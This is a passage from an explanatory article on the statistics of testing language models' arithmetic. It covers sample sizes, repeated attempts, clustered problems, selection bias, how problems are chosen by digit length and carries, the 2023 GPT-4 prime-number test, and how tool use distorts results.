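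The one-sided column gives only a lower limit on accuracy, so it allows the full 5% risk of error at that end. The two-sided intervals allow 2.5% at each end, so their lower limits are slightly lower. The choice hardly matters with 35 or more problems. The rule of three gives too low a limit for seven problems and a useless one for a single problem, so the exact formula is better when there are very few problems.

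The same formula gives the number of problems a test needs. To support a claim that a model is at least 99% accurate, the model must answer 299 problems without an error. For 99.9%, it must answer 2,995. If the tester allows one error, the 99% claim requires 473 problems.

A good model can easily fail such a test. A model that is 99.5% accurate meets the 99% standard but has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 problems right. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 74%. A tester who expects occasional errors should plan a larger test that allows for a few of them, and should set the number of problems beforehand. Adding problems after a disappointing result and stopping as soon as the total looks good enough makes the stated confidence level wrong.

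*Flawed Model QED-1 Does Math ×60,000 Faster Than Claude*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, includes a small test of this kind. The post describes a hoax in which the writer presented an ordinary arithmetic program as a new AI model. The program correctly answered all 15,023 problems in the arithmetic part of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. For comparison, the writer gave 40 of those problems to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, with tools disabled. It got all 40 right and gave the same answers whenever the writer asked again.

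If the 40 problems were as representative as a random sample, Fable 5's error rate on the whole set was below about 7.2%. That is good evidence against the idea that language models are hopeless at arithmetic. But an error rate of 7.2% would mean more than 1,000 wrong answers in the full set, so the test can't establish the post's claim that the program "matches Claude's arithmetic". The program answered every problem in the set, so its score has no sampling error.

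The post calls the 40 problems a "deterministic sample", meaning that the same rule would pick the same problems every time. Such a sample can represent the full set well, for example if the rule takes problems at regular intervals from a shuffled list, but the post doesn't give the rule. Asking the same 40 problems again showed that Fable 5 was consistent on them, but it didn't add any problems to the sample, so it gives little evidence about the other 14,983.

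### Comparing two models

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 95%, and a tester gives each its own random set of problems. The test's power is the chance that it will detect the difference. Testers often aim for 80% power, while limiting the chance of a false alarm, when the models are really equal, to 5%. The number of problems for each model is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

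The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For accuracies of 90% and 95%, the two variances are 0.09 and 0.0475, and n is about 430 problems per model. With 100 problems per model, the tester would have about a 27% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 90% from 91% takes about 13,500 problems per model, because the difference is squared in the denominator.

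Comparing two models usually takes fewer problems if both answer the same ones. Only the problems that exactly one model gets right provide evidence about which is better. If these make up a share d of all problems, and the models' accuracies differ by δ, the difference in scores on a single problem has variance d − δ².

In every 100 problems, the weaker model makes about ten errors and the stronger one about five. If their errors were independent, only one model would be right on about 14 of the 100, and the tester would need about 430 problems, as before. If instead four of the stronger model's five errors are on problems that the weaker model also gets wrong, the weaker model alone is wrong on six problems and the stronger model alone on one. In that case d is 7%, and about 210 shared problems are enough.

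Miller notes that giving both models the same problems makes the comparison more precise without extra testing, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. That seems likely for arithmetic, since long products are harder than short ones for nearly every model. The gain disappears if each model makes errors at random, regardless of the problem. Bowyer and colleagues note that using the same problems can even increase the variance if the two models tend to fail on different ones.

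In a worked example, Miller calculates that a tester needs 969 shared questions to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power, and concludes that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions. The example's answer should be about 727. Miller assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which makes the variance of the difference 1/12, not the 1/9 that Miller uses. Aiming for 1,000 is still reasonable, since the example leaves out the random variation between attempts.

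With a handful of problems, a tester can compare two setups without formulas by counting the problems on which their results differ. *Emotion Prompts Don't Help. Reasoning Does*, a companion to *LLM Mental Math* by the same author, tried different prompts on ten multiplications per model. When the prompt changed, one Gemini model did worse on three of the ten and better on none, so its score fell by 30 percentage points. But if the prompt made no difference, three changes would all go in the same direction one time in four. That chance falls below 5% only when there are at least six changes. The author warns that the results for single models are not statistically significant.

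### Why repeats do not replace new problems

Asking each problem several times produces more answers, but they aren't independent evidence about other problems. Suppose the model has a chance xᵢ of getting problem i right. The scores then vary for two reasons. The chances xᵢ differ from problem to problem, and their variance is B, the variance between problems. The model may also get the same problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is W, the variance within problems. B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average of xᵢ.

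If a tester draws n problems and asks each K times,

variance of the accuracy = B/n + W/(nK).

Repeats reduce only the W term. However many times the model answers the same problems, the variance can't fall below B/n, because the tester may have drawn an unusually easy or hard set.

Suppose a model always gets 72% of problems right, always gets 12% wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 16%. Its accuracy is 80%, B is 0.12 and W is 0.04.

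| Test | Answers to mark | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 problems, once each | 7 | 15.1 points |
| 7 problems, five times each | 35 | 13.5 points |
| 7 problems, any number of times | unlimited | at least 13.1 points |
| 35 problems, once each | 35 | 6.8 points |

Asking seven problems five times each gives only about as much precision as asking nine different problems once. A tester who pooled the 35 answers and used the ordinary formula would report a standard error of about 6.8 points, half the correct figure. Miller warns against pooling for this reason, and recommends averaging the repeats for each problem and calculating the standard error from those averages.

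The difference is even larger for perfect scores. This 80% model would get everything right about once in 2,500 tests with 35 different problems, but about once in ten tests with seven problems asked five times each, because only seven problems have to be easy for it.

If the total number of answers is fixed at N, the variance is (KB + W)/N, which is smallest when K is 1. Asking each problem only once therefore gives the most precise estimate of average accuracy. Repeats can be worthwhile when experts have to write the questions, because a new question may then cost far more than another answer to an old one. In one of Miller's examples, where W is twice B, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it in half. Arithmetic tests rarely need such repeats, since a short program can produce thousands of problems and their answers.

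Measuring consistency requires more than one attempt per problem. Two attempts are enough to separate B from W. The chance that exactly one of two attempts at problem i succeeds is 2xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), so W is half the share of problems with one success and one failure. In the example, that share would be 8%. Estimating pass^4, the chance that four attempts all succeed, requires at least four attempts at each problem.

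Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always pick its most probable token, which removes W but can increase B. Miller advises against this unless the purpose is to study the model at that setting. For example, if a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6 with ordinary sampling. At temperature 0, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, so W falls to 0 but B rises to 1/4, and the total is unchanged. Accuracy can also change. If the chances are spread evenly between one third and 1, the average is 67% with sampling but 75% at temperature 0.

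For direct answers from an open model, a better way to remove W is to read the model's token probabilities. Miller describes this for single-token answers. For a longer number, the tester can multiply the probability of each correct token, given the correct ones before it, to get the chance that the model would write exactly that number. This gives xᵢ without sampling, although B/n remains.

### Seven products, five times each

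*LLM Mental Math* used the seven-by-five design. Its problems were 12 × 12, 123 × 456, 1,234 × 5,678, 12,345 × 6,789, 123,456 × 789,012, 1,234,567 × 8,901,234 and 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models solved six of the seven and many other models solved four. No model solved the last problem, but the page had the wrong reference answer for it at the time.

Three models had perfect scores in the June 2026 update. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34 of its 35 answers right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Mini got 30 each. Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10.

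A score of 35 out of 35 is good evidence about those seven products. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that the model's average chance of getting them right is above 91.8%, even if some of the seven are harder for it than others. For any one product, five right answers in five attempts only show that the chance is above about 55%, at the same confidence level.

The score of 35 out of 35 is much weaker evidence about multiplication in general. Even if the author had drawn the seven problems at random, they would count as only seven correct answers, and the exact one-sided lower limit would be 65%, not 92%. But the author chose the problems, mostly with digits in sequence, and used only one of each size. A single product of two nine-digit numbers can't show how accuracy varies among such products. The result does rule out the claim that these models can't multiply nine-digit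 numbers at all.

It also can't rank the leading models. Qwen's one error in 35 attempts could easily be chance, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6's three errors may all have come from one difficult product. A model would score 30 if it always failed on the hardest product and never on the others, but it could also score 30 by making occasional errors across several products. Those two models would behave very differently on new problems. Results for each product would help to tell them apart.

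### Problems that resemble each other

A second problem can add little information if it is very similar to the first, and a repeat is the extreme case. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this effect with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems in which each template produces many variants with different details. Qiu gave a small mathematics model many tests of 100 problems each. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

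The textbook correction for related problems is the design effect, by which the variance of an ordinary random sample has to be multiplied:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of problems in each group, and ρ is the share of the total variance between groups. In the seven-by-five example, ρ is 0.12/0.16, or 0.75, so the design effect is 4 and 35 answers provide as much information as 8.75 independent ones. Qiu found almost the same ρ, 0.74, for variants of a template. For the model Qiu tested, changing the details of a word problem therefore added little more information than repeating the same question does in the example.

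In Qiu's measurements, the standard deviation increased about 3.5 times, more than the 2.8 times the formula predicts. The 100-template tests used a large share of the available templates, so their scores varied less than the formula assumes.

Results within other groups are much less correlated. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, ρ was only about 0.04 for tasks from the same software project. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn from all the projects. A tester therefore has to measure ρ or avoid using groups. In arithmetic, ten wordings of one sum are probably more like GSM-Symbolic's variants than like separate programming tasks.

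Ignoring the groups makes the error bars far too small. In Qiu's ten-template tests, the ordinary 95% interval contained the target accuracy only 51% of the time. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between scores in the same group. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on these also have too little coverage in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group had the right coverage at every size they tried. Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which brought the coverage for average accuracy back to between 93% and 98%. A tester can avoid this problem by generating independent random sums.

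### An exam made from failures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested how consistently 18 models answer easy questions. It used 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. About three fifths of the prompts include an image, and the tasks range from counting objects to following instructions.

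The main measure in Humanity's First Exam is family pass^4. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four attempts, or 16 right answers out of 16. Family pass@4 gives credit for solving a family at least once. The models had no access to web search or code.

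The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and scored 100% on family pass@4. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. A developer who looked only at family pass@4 would see no room for the leading models to improve on these questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, got 97.8% of single attempts right and scored 92.4% on family pass^4. If each answer had independently had a 97.8% chance of being right, the model would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families. Its errors must therefore have been concentrated in a few families. For this model, B was a large part of the variance, so extra attempts at the same prompts would have done little to improve the estimate of its average accuracy.

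The exam's error bars account for this. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, DeepMind calculated them by resampling whole families, which made the effective sample size 136, not 544. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a standard error of up to about 2.3 points. Faisal gives 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. If these scores are treated as independent, the 6.8-point difference has a standard error of about 5, which is too large to rank the two models. A paired comparison might be able to rank them, since both answered the same questions.

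The exam can't support a conclusion about arithmetic because only three of its families, or 12 prompts, test general arithmetic, which covers basic whole-number problems, money and simple addition. A perfect score on all 12 would show only that a model's success rate on such families is above 37%, even if DeepMind had chosen the families at random.

Kelly and colleagues asked five models each candidate question four times and kept the question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This is a sensible way to find questions that models still get wrong, which was their aim, but it means that readers can't use the scores to estimate how often models get simple questions right.

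Suppose models always get 950 of 1,000 candidate questions right and get each of the other 50 right 80% of the time. Their average accuracy is 99%. The panel would make at least one mistake on nearly all of the 50 and on none of the 950, so the exam would consist almost entirely of the harder questions, and models would score about 80% on it.

The size of this bias depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If the models instead had the same 99% chance on every question, about 18% of the questions would get into the exam through bad luck, and the models would be right 99% of the time on new attempts. We can't tell which case applies from the chosen questions alone, because that also depends on the questions DeepMind threw away. Selection can also distort comparisons between models, because the questions were picked partly for the mistakes of the models on the panel and not for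 those of later models.

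## Choosing the problems

A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which problems the tester chooses. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, reports that with some solved examples in the prompt, the model got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit ones, about 25% of four-digit ones and 9 or 10% of five-digit ones. A tester could correctly have reported an accuracy of about 54% by using equal numbers of each, or about 10% by drawing both numbers uniformly from 0 to 99,999, as OpenAI did for its five-digit test.

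### Setting the number of digits

About 90% of the whole numbers from 1 to 999,999 have six digits, 9% have five, and only 0.1% have three or fewer. If a tester draws numbers uniformly at random from that range to make 1,000 two-number sums, only about two of the sums will include a number with three digits or fewer. The test will mostly measure six-digit arithmetic, even if the tester describes it as a test of arithmetic up to a million.

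The remedy is to choose the length of the numbers first and then their digits. Each combination of operation and length becomes a stratum, a group of problems that the tester samples and reports separately. For a stratum of d-digit numbers, the tester draws each operand uniformly from 10^(d−1) to 10^d − 1. OpenAI came close to this in 2020, when it used ten separate tasks with 2,000 random problems each. But its "two-digit" numbers ran from 0 to 99, so about 19% of those problems had at least one single-digit number.

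In multiplication problems, the lengths of both operands can vary, so the strata form a grid with one operand's length along each side. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, used such grids to test OpenAI's models. He said in the university's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024) that o1, an early reasoning model, struggled once the numbers had more than nine digits, while GPT-4o had trouble even with four-digit numbers.

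Deng read this as a failure to generalise. A student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can also multiply ten-digit ones, and Deng argued that language models typically can't make that step. A grid can test this. Long multiplication of two nine-digit numbers takes 81 single-digit products, and ten-digit numbers take 100. If a model follows a correct procedure, has the same small chance of error at each product, and gets 90% of nine-digit problems right, it should get 0.9^(100/81), or about 88%, of ten-digit problems right. A small decline like that would point to occasional slips, while a sharp drop from one length to the next would support Deng's reading.

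The lengths also have to suit the test condition. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used 1,000 random products of four-digit numbers, because most models already got more than 90% of three-digit products right without reasoning, and five-digit products were too hard for even the leading models. At either of those lengths, nearly every model would have scored about the same. When models can write out their working, the useful lengths are much longer, so a tester who doesn't know the range should try a few problems at widely spaced lengths before fixing the strata.

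### Familiar products and fresh ones

People trying out a chatbot often choose 12 × 12, which a model can answer from memory, or numbers with their digits in order. A model may also have memorized the answer to the hardest problem in *LLM Mental Math*, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, despite its length, because people like to post such products with their answers. Random pairs of nine-digit numbers would have given better evidence.

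Choosing numbers at random makes it unlikely that the model has memorized the answers, provided the numbers are long enough. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a model's training text could easily contain all of their products. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers.

OpenAI checked whether GPT-3 could have memorised its arithmetic test by searching the training data for the problems. It looked for the 2,000 three-digit additions, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", and found 17. It found two of the 2,000 three-digit subtractions. Even if GPT-3 had answered all 17 additions correctly from memory, excluding them would have lowered its addition score only from 80.2% to 80.0%. The search could have missed problems in other forms, such as a table or a sentence like "add 345 to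 678". But GPT-3's wrong answers also suggested that it was calculating, because it often failed to carry a 1, which would be an unlikely mistake if it were recalling memorised answers.

An outsider can't search a commercial model's training data to check whether it contains the test problems, so the test needs new ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a program that generates problems from a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Its multiplication problems have operands of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 15 digits, and changing one integer makes them harder. The paper's main criticism of fixed sets of problems is that they stop distinguishing between models once the best models get everything right.

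A published seed lets other people recreate the problems and check the results, but it also lets a developer train on them, even by accident. A tester can mostly avoid this, and still let others check the results, by using a new seed for each round and publishing it afterwards. The program that computes the reference answers needs to use exact whole numbers, as Python does by default. JavaScript rounds very large whole numbers, which caused the wrong reference answer in *LLM Mental Math*.

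### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues at Google gave their 10,000 random sums, 100 for each length, to seven systems: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution. With only 100 sums at a given length, a dip of a few points could easily be chance. The group pooled lengths to find that GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was divisible by three. Those lengths supplied 3,300 sums and the others 6,700, and the gap in accuracy was clearly larger than the standard errors. A tester who tried only a few round lengths, such as 30, 60 and 90 digits, would have tested GPT-5 only on the lengths where it did better.

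The group also sorted the wrong answers and found that two kinds of error explained most of them. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as though one of them had been shifted by one or more places. For example, the sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the second number one place to the left makes it 1,234,560 and the total 1,790,115. The group counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of the total for some shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass that check about 0.002% of the time.

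The other kind is a borderline carry. In 11 + 19, the right-hand column adds up to exactly 10, and a model that fails to carry gives an answer in the twenties. In 10 + 19, the same column adds up to 9, and a model that carries anyway gives an answer in the thirties. The group looked only at the first wrong digit from the left, since that error may have caused any errors after it.

Carrying errors and misaligned numbers together made up 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude mostly got carries wrong, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers. When Claude and GPT-4o misaligned numbers, they were usually off by three places, which fits the three-digit tokens they appear to use. The Gemini models and Gemma, which seem to use single-digit tokens, were usually off by one place. Although their slips were smaller, the models with single-digit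 tokens tended to misalign numbers more often overall. Some models also produced runaway answers, a few of them thousands of digits long.

The leading newer models do much better. *Sketchpad* (November 2026) presents a system in which a small model does written arithmetic one step at a time while an ordinary program manages the layout. The paper compares it with ten other models on 220 preregistered problems, 20 at each length, covering sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Sketchpad got all 220 right, and the best of the other ten got 217. Bie and colleagues' finding that every model without tools fails badly at long addition is therefore out of date. Twenty problems per length is still a small sample, since a model that gets all 20 right could have an error rate of up to about 14% at that length.

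### Carries

Two sums of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty, and Bie and colleagues' results show how to measure the difference. A column is borderline if its two digits plus any carry from the right total 9 or 10. In a long random sum, a column receives a carry about half the time. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9, nine to 8 and nine to 10. A column totals exactly 9 when its digits add up to 9 without a carry or 8 with one, so the chance is half of 10% plus half of 9%, or 9.5%. The chance of exactly 10 is the same, so about 19% of columns are borderline.

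Now suppose that a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and never makes any other mistake. With n borderline columns, the chance that the whole sum is right is

(1 − p)^n.

The group tested this on sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, which are typically about 75 digits long. If a model got 74% of those right, then (1 − p)^15 = 0.74, where p is the chance of an error at each borderline column, so p is about 2%. That value of p then predicts the model's accuracy on other sums.

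| Sum | Borderline columns | Predicted accuracy at p = 2% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 digits, no borderline columns | 0 | 100% |
| 20 digits, typical | 4 | 92.2% |
| 20 digits, all columns borderline | 20 | 66.8% |
| 100 digits, typical | 19 | 68.1% |

An awkward 20-digit sum should be about as hard for this model as an ordinary 100-digit one.

Some value of p will fit any model's error rate at n = 15, so the group also checked where the first mistakes occurred. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting exactly i borderline columns right before the first mistake is p(1 − p)^i. The observed first mistakes followed this pattern closely for Gemma 3 27B and roughly for most of the others. Several models were less likely than predicted to make their first mistake at the last borderline column, close to the units digit. The check left out sums that failed in other ways, so the formula would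 overestimate the total accuracy of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mostly failed by misaligning the numbers.

Random sums contain many columns whose digits add up to 9, but very few long runs of them. For example, 48,271 + 51,728 makes 99,999 with no carrying, but 48,271 + 51,729 makes 100,000, with a carry through every column. A model that writes the answer from left to right must account for that carry before it writes the first digit.

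*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) shows how a random test can miss rare sums that make a model fail. An AI agent wrote an adding procedure directly into the weights of small Qwen models. In all ten sessions, the resulting model correctly answered 3,000 random sums, 100 at each length from 1 to 30 digits. But the reports from all ten sessions state that the model can fail when the digits in each of several neighbouring columns add up to 9. The number of columns needed was between 5 and 8, depending on the session. A random 30-digit sum contains a run of five such columns only about once in 4,000 times, and a run of eight about once in five million. Most of the 3,000 sums were shorter, so the test probably didn't include even one run of five.

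Anyone who wants to test long carries therefore has to build the problems. They can choose the first number at random, make each digit of the second number 9 minus the digit above it for as many columns as the chain should last, and put a column that adds up to 10 or more immediately to the right of those columns. These sums should form a separate stratum, because mixing them with the random ones would make the average reflect a kind of addition that hardly anyone does.

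### Every small product and a sample of larger ones

For small numbers, a tester can use every problem instead of sampling. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, including every pair of numbers with up to two digits each. For larger numbers, they drew pairs at random, without repeats.

| Digits | Possible pairs | Pairs tested |
|---|---:|---:|
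| 1 × 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 1 × 2 | 810 | 810 |
| 2 × 2 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| 2 × 3 | 81,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 × 4 | 810,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 × 3 | 810,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 × 4 | 8,100,000 | 1,000 |

The prompt was a multiplication problem followed by an equals sign, and the models had at most ten tokens for the answer, so this tested direct answers, without written working. Overall accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama 3.2 3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which scored higher than another Qwen model with more than twice as many parameters.

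Those overall figures depend on the mixture, because nearly half of the problems were two digits by two. Any overall accuracy is a weighted average,

overall accuracy = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where each p is the accuracy in one stratum and each w is that stratum's share of the total. Gemma 4 E2B scored 40% on 2 × 2, 18% on 2 × 3, 11.6% on 2 × 4, 2.6% on 3 × 3 and 0.8% on 3 × 4. Its overall score of 28.8% implies that it got nearly all of the smallest products right. If all seven strata counted equally, its accuracy would be about 39%. If every possible pair counted equally it would be about 2%, since most possible pairs are three digits by four. None of these is the model's true accuracy at multiplication. A shopkeeper who mostly multiplies one-digit quantities by two-digit prices should choose weights to match, and anyone without a particular use in mind should read the strata separately.

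The results also suggest that carries matter in multiplication. Bolton and colleagues counted how many columns in each long multiplication pass a carry to the next. For example, 40 × 22 has none and 99 × 55 has three. Accuracy fell as the count rose, except in 3-digit by 4-digit problems, where those without carries were too rare to compare. It's hard to say how much of this drop comes from the carrying itself, because problems without carries need small digits and often contain zeros, and both make them easier for other reasons.

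The multiplication errors looked different from addition errors. Wen and colleagues had earlier proposed that long additions go wrong when a carry is close to the boundary between two values. Bolton and colleagues fitted this account to Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit products, and it did worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one 92.7% of the time. A random wrong digit would match 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits share the right one's parity. The Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern. A tester therefore can't substitute addition for multiplication, or small models from one family for those from another.

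### Zeros and arithmetic load

The product 4,700 × 3,600 has two four-digit operands, but it is really 47 × 36 with four zeros on the end. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, took account of this by generating numbers from templates that fix where the zeros go. They then defined a measure of difficulty called arithmetic load:

C = total digits × non-zero digits,

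counting the digits of both operands together. For 47 × 36 there are four digits and none are zero, so C is 16.

The measure is related to the work in long multiplication. If the operands have n and m digits, of which s and t are not zero, the method needs st products of non-zero digits. For a given s + t, the product st is largest when s and t are equal, so

st ≤ (s + t)²/4 ≤ (n + m)(s + t)/4 = C/4.

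Two five-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 100 and need at most, and in fact exactly, 25 digit products.

Balter and colleagues gave models 10,000 multiplications in several forms, including typed numerals, images and speech, and fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from C. For GPT-5.4 and typed numerals, the curve is

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1614C − 11.08)).

| Problem | Total digits | Non-zero digits | C | Predicted accuracy |
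|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,700 × 3,600 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 99.7% |
| 472 × 396 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 99.5% |
| 4,728 × 3,615 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 68% |
| 47,283 × 36,159 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.6% |

The prediction for the first product is far closer to the prediction for the second than to the one for the third, even though the first and third have operands of the same length. A tester who included many round numbers in a four-digit stratum would therefore greatly overestimate how well the model does four-digit multiplication in general.

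Predicted accuracy fell to 50% at a load of about 53 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69 for GPT-5.4, 70 for Grok 4.20 and 74 for the larger of two Qwen models. In most cases, the form of the problem mattered less than its load, but Grok's 50% point fell from 70 to 51 when it had to read the numbers as words in an image.

This decline is much too steep to come from independent random errors. If GPT-5.4 got 99.5% of three-digit products right and made errors at a constant rate per digit product, it would still get about 98.6% of five-digit products right, not 0.6%. A likely cause is the limit on how much a network can calculate without writing anything down. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results fit that explanation. It made no errors up to a load of 100 and began to fail only at about 360, roughly the load of two ten-digit numbers, but it also produced at least ten times as much text as the other models,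 so much of its lead may come from written working.

Load is only a rough guide to difficulty. For most models and formats, it explained about half or more of the variation in results. It doesn't count carries, and it gives some quite different problems the same value. If there are no zeros, multiplying a two-digit number by an eight-digit number has a load of 100, the same as multiplying two five-digit numbers, but the first takes 16 digit products and the second takes 25. Balter and colleagues acknowledge that load doesn't always rank problems correctly by difficulty. They found that measures which count carries explained little more. In test design, load is most useful for checking that two strata meant to be equally hard really are.

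### Signs, decimals and division

Each operation also needs its own stratum, and testers can't safely assume which will be harder. GPT-3 got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right but 80.2% of three-digit additions. OpenAI drew both numbers in a subtraction from the same range, so nearly half of the right answers were negative, as in 34 − 53 = −19. A tester who always puts the larger number first leaves out problems with negative answers.

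Decimal problems belong in separate strata depending on whether their numbers have the same number of decimal places. A test made only of prices, all with two decimal places, would have missed the trouble that the chat version of GPT-5 had with 5.9 − 5.11.

Dividing one random whole number by another rarely gives a whole number. If the answers should be whole numbers, the tester can draw the divisor and the answer at random and multiply them to get the number to divide. If the test allows remainders, the prompt has to give a rule for negative numbers. Whole-number division of −7 by 2 gives −4 in Python, which rounds down, and −3 in C, which rounds towards zero, so a model could lose marks for following the wrong convention rather than for bad arithmetic. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* also used expressions with five to seven nested operations, including whole-number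 division and remainders, on numbers from −99 to 99.

Four operations, five lengths, three levels of carrying and two signs make 120 combinations, and testing each with 100 problems would take 12,000 problems. Few testers need that many. Someone testing a claim about invoices needs only positive amounts with two decimal places at a few realistic lengths, and can use all of the problems on those.

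### The prime-number test of 2023

Choosing numbers at random doesn't make a test reliable if every question has the same right answer. In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers. They put 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?" to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

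The result spread quickly, partly because many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money. Fortune (2023) wrongly described the percentages as the share of times GPT-4 was right about a single number, 17077. The 500 questions were about different numbers, all of them prime.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, in the same range of 1,000 to 20,000. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. By their account, all four versions were equally bad, and the update had changed which answer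 GPT-4 gave by default.

For a yes-or-no test, let s be the model's accuracy when the right answer is yes, t its accuracy when the right answer is no, and π the share of questions whose right answer is yes. Then

accuracy = πs + (1 − π)t.

When every number in a test is prime, a model's accuracy on composite numbers has no effect on its score. Suppose, to simplify, that the March version called a number prime 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4% of the time, whatever the number was. On a test of only primes, the March version would score 97.6% and the June version 2.4%. On a random sample of the numbers from 1,000 to 20,000, about 11% of which are prime, the March version would score about 13% and the June version about 87%. On an equal mix of primes and composites, both would score about 50%.

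| Test | March | June |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Random numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | 12.9% | 87.1% |
| Half primes, half composites | 50% | 50% |

The second row shows that drawing the numbers at random would have replaced the spurious collapse with an equally spurious improvement. Only the balanced test shows that neither version could tell the two kinds of number apart.

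Chen and colleagues had offered a different explanation. They had asked the models to reason step by step, and in June GPT-4 mostly stopped doing so. Its average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this but thought it made little difference, because even the long replies left out the calculations. In one, GPT-4 listed the primes it would have to try as divisors of 19,997, then said that none divided it, without doing any of the divisions.

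Chen and colleagues were right that the service had changed, and the change would have been a real problem for a customer whose program relied on the old behaviour. But their test could not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability, because it did not show that the March version had that ability.

A yes-or-no test of arithmetic should therefore contain equal numbers of both answers, in random order, and the tester should report s and t separately as well as their average. For the "no" questions, Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't take a shortcut such as looking at the last digit. This precaution excluded about 95% of the composites in their range, so their result covers only the hardest 5%. A fuller test would include the easy composites as a separate stratum. It could also ask for the smallest prime factor of each number, so that a fixed habit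 of saying yes or no would help a model very little.

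## How calculators and code interpreters distort the result

Even well-chosen problems can't measure a model's own arithmetic if a calculator answers some of them. *Reasoning is not model improvement* (QueensGambit, October 2025) argues that o1, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, normally multiplies large numbers by writing and running Python code rather than working out the product itself. QueensGambit posted the essay to Hacker News and asked readers whether this was accurate.

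Simon Willison replied with records of two API requests to multiply 87,654,321 by 98,765,432. He sent one to o1 with no tools, which got the right answer, 8,657,216,880,231,672, by writing out a long multiplication. He sent the other to GPT-5 with Python available, which it used.

### One tool call, step by step

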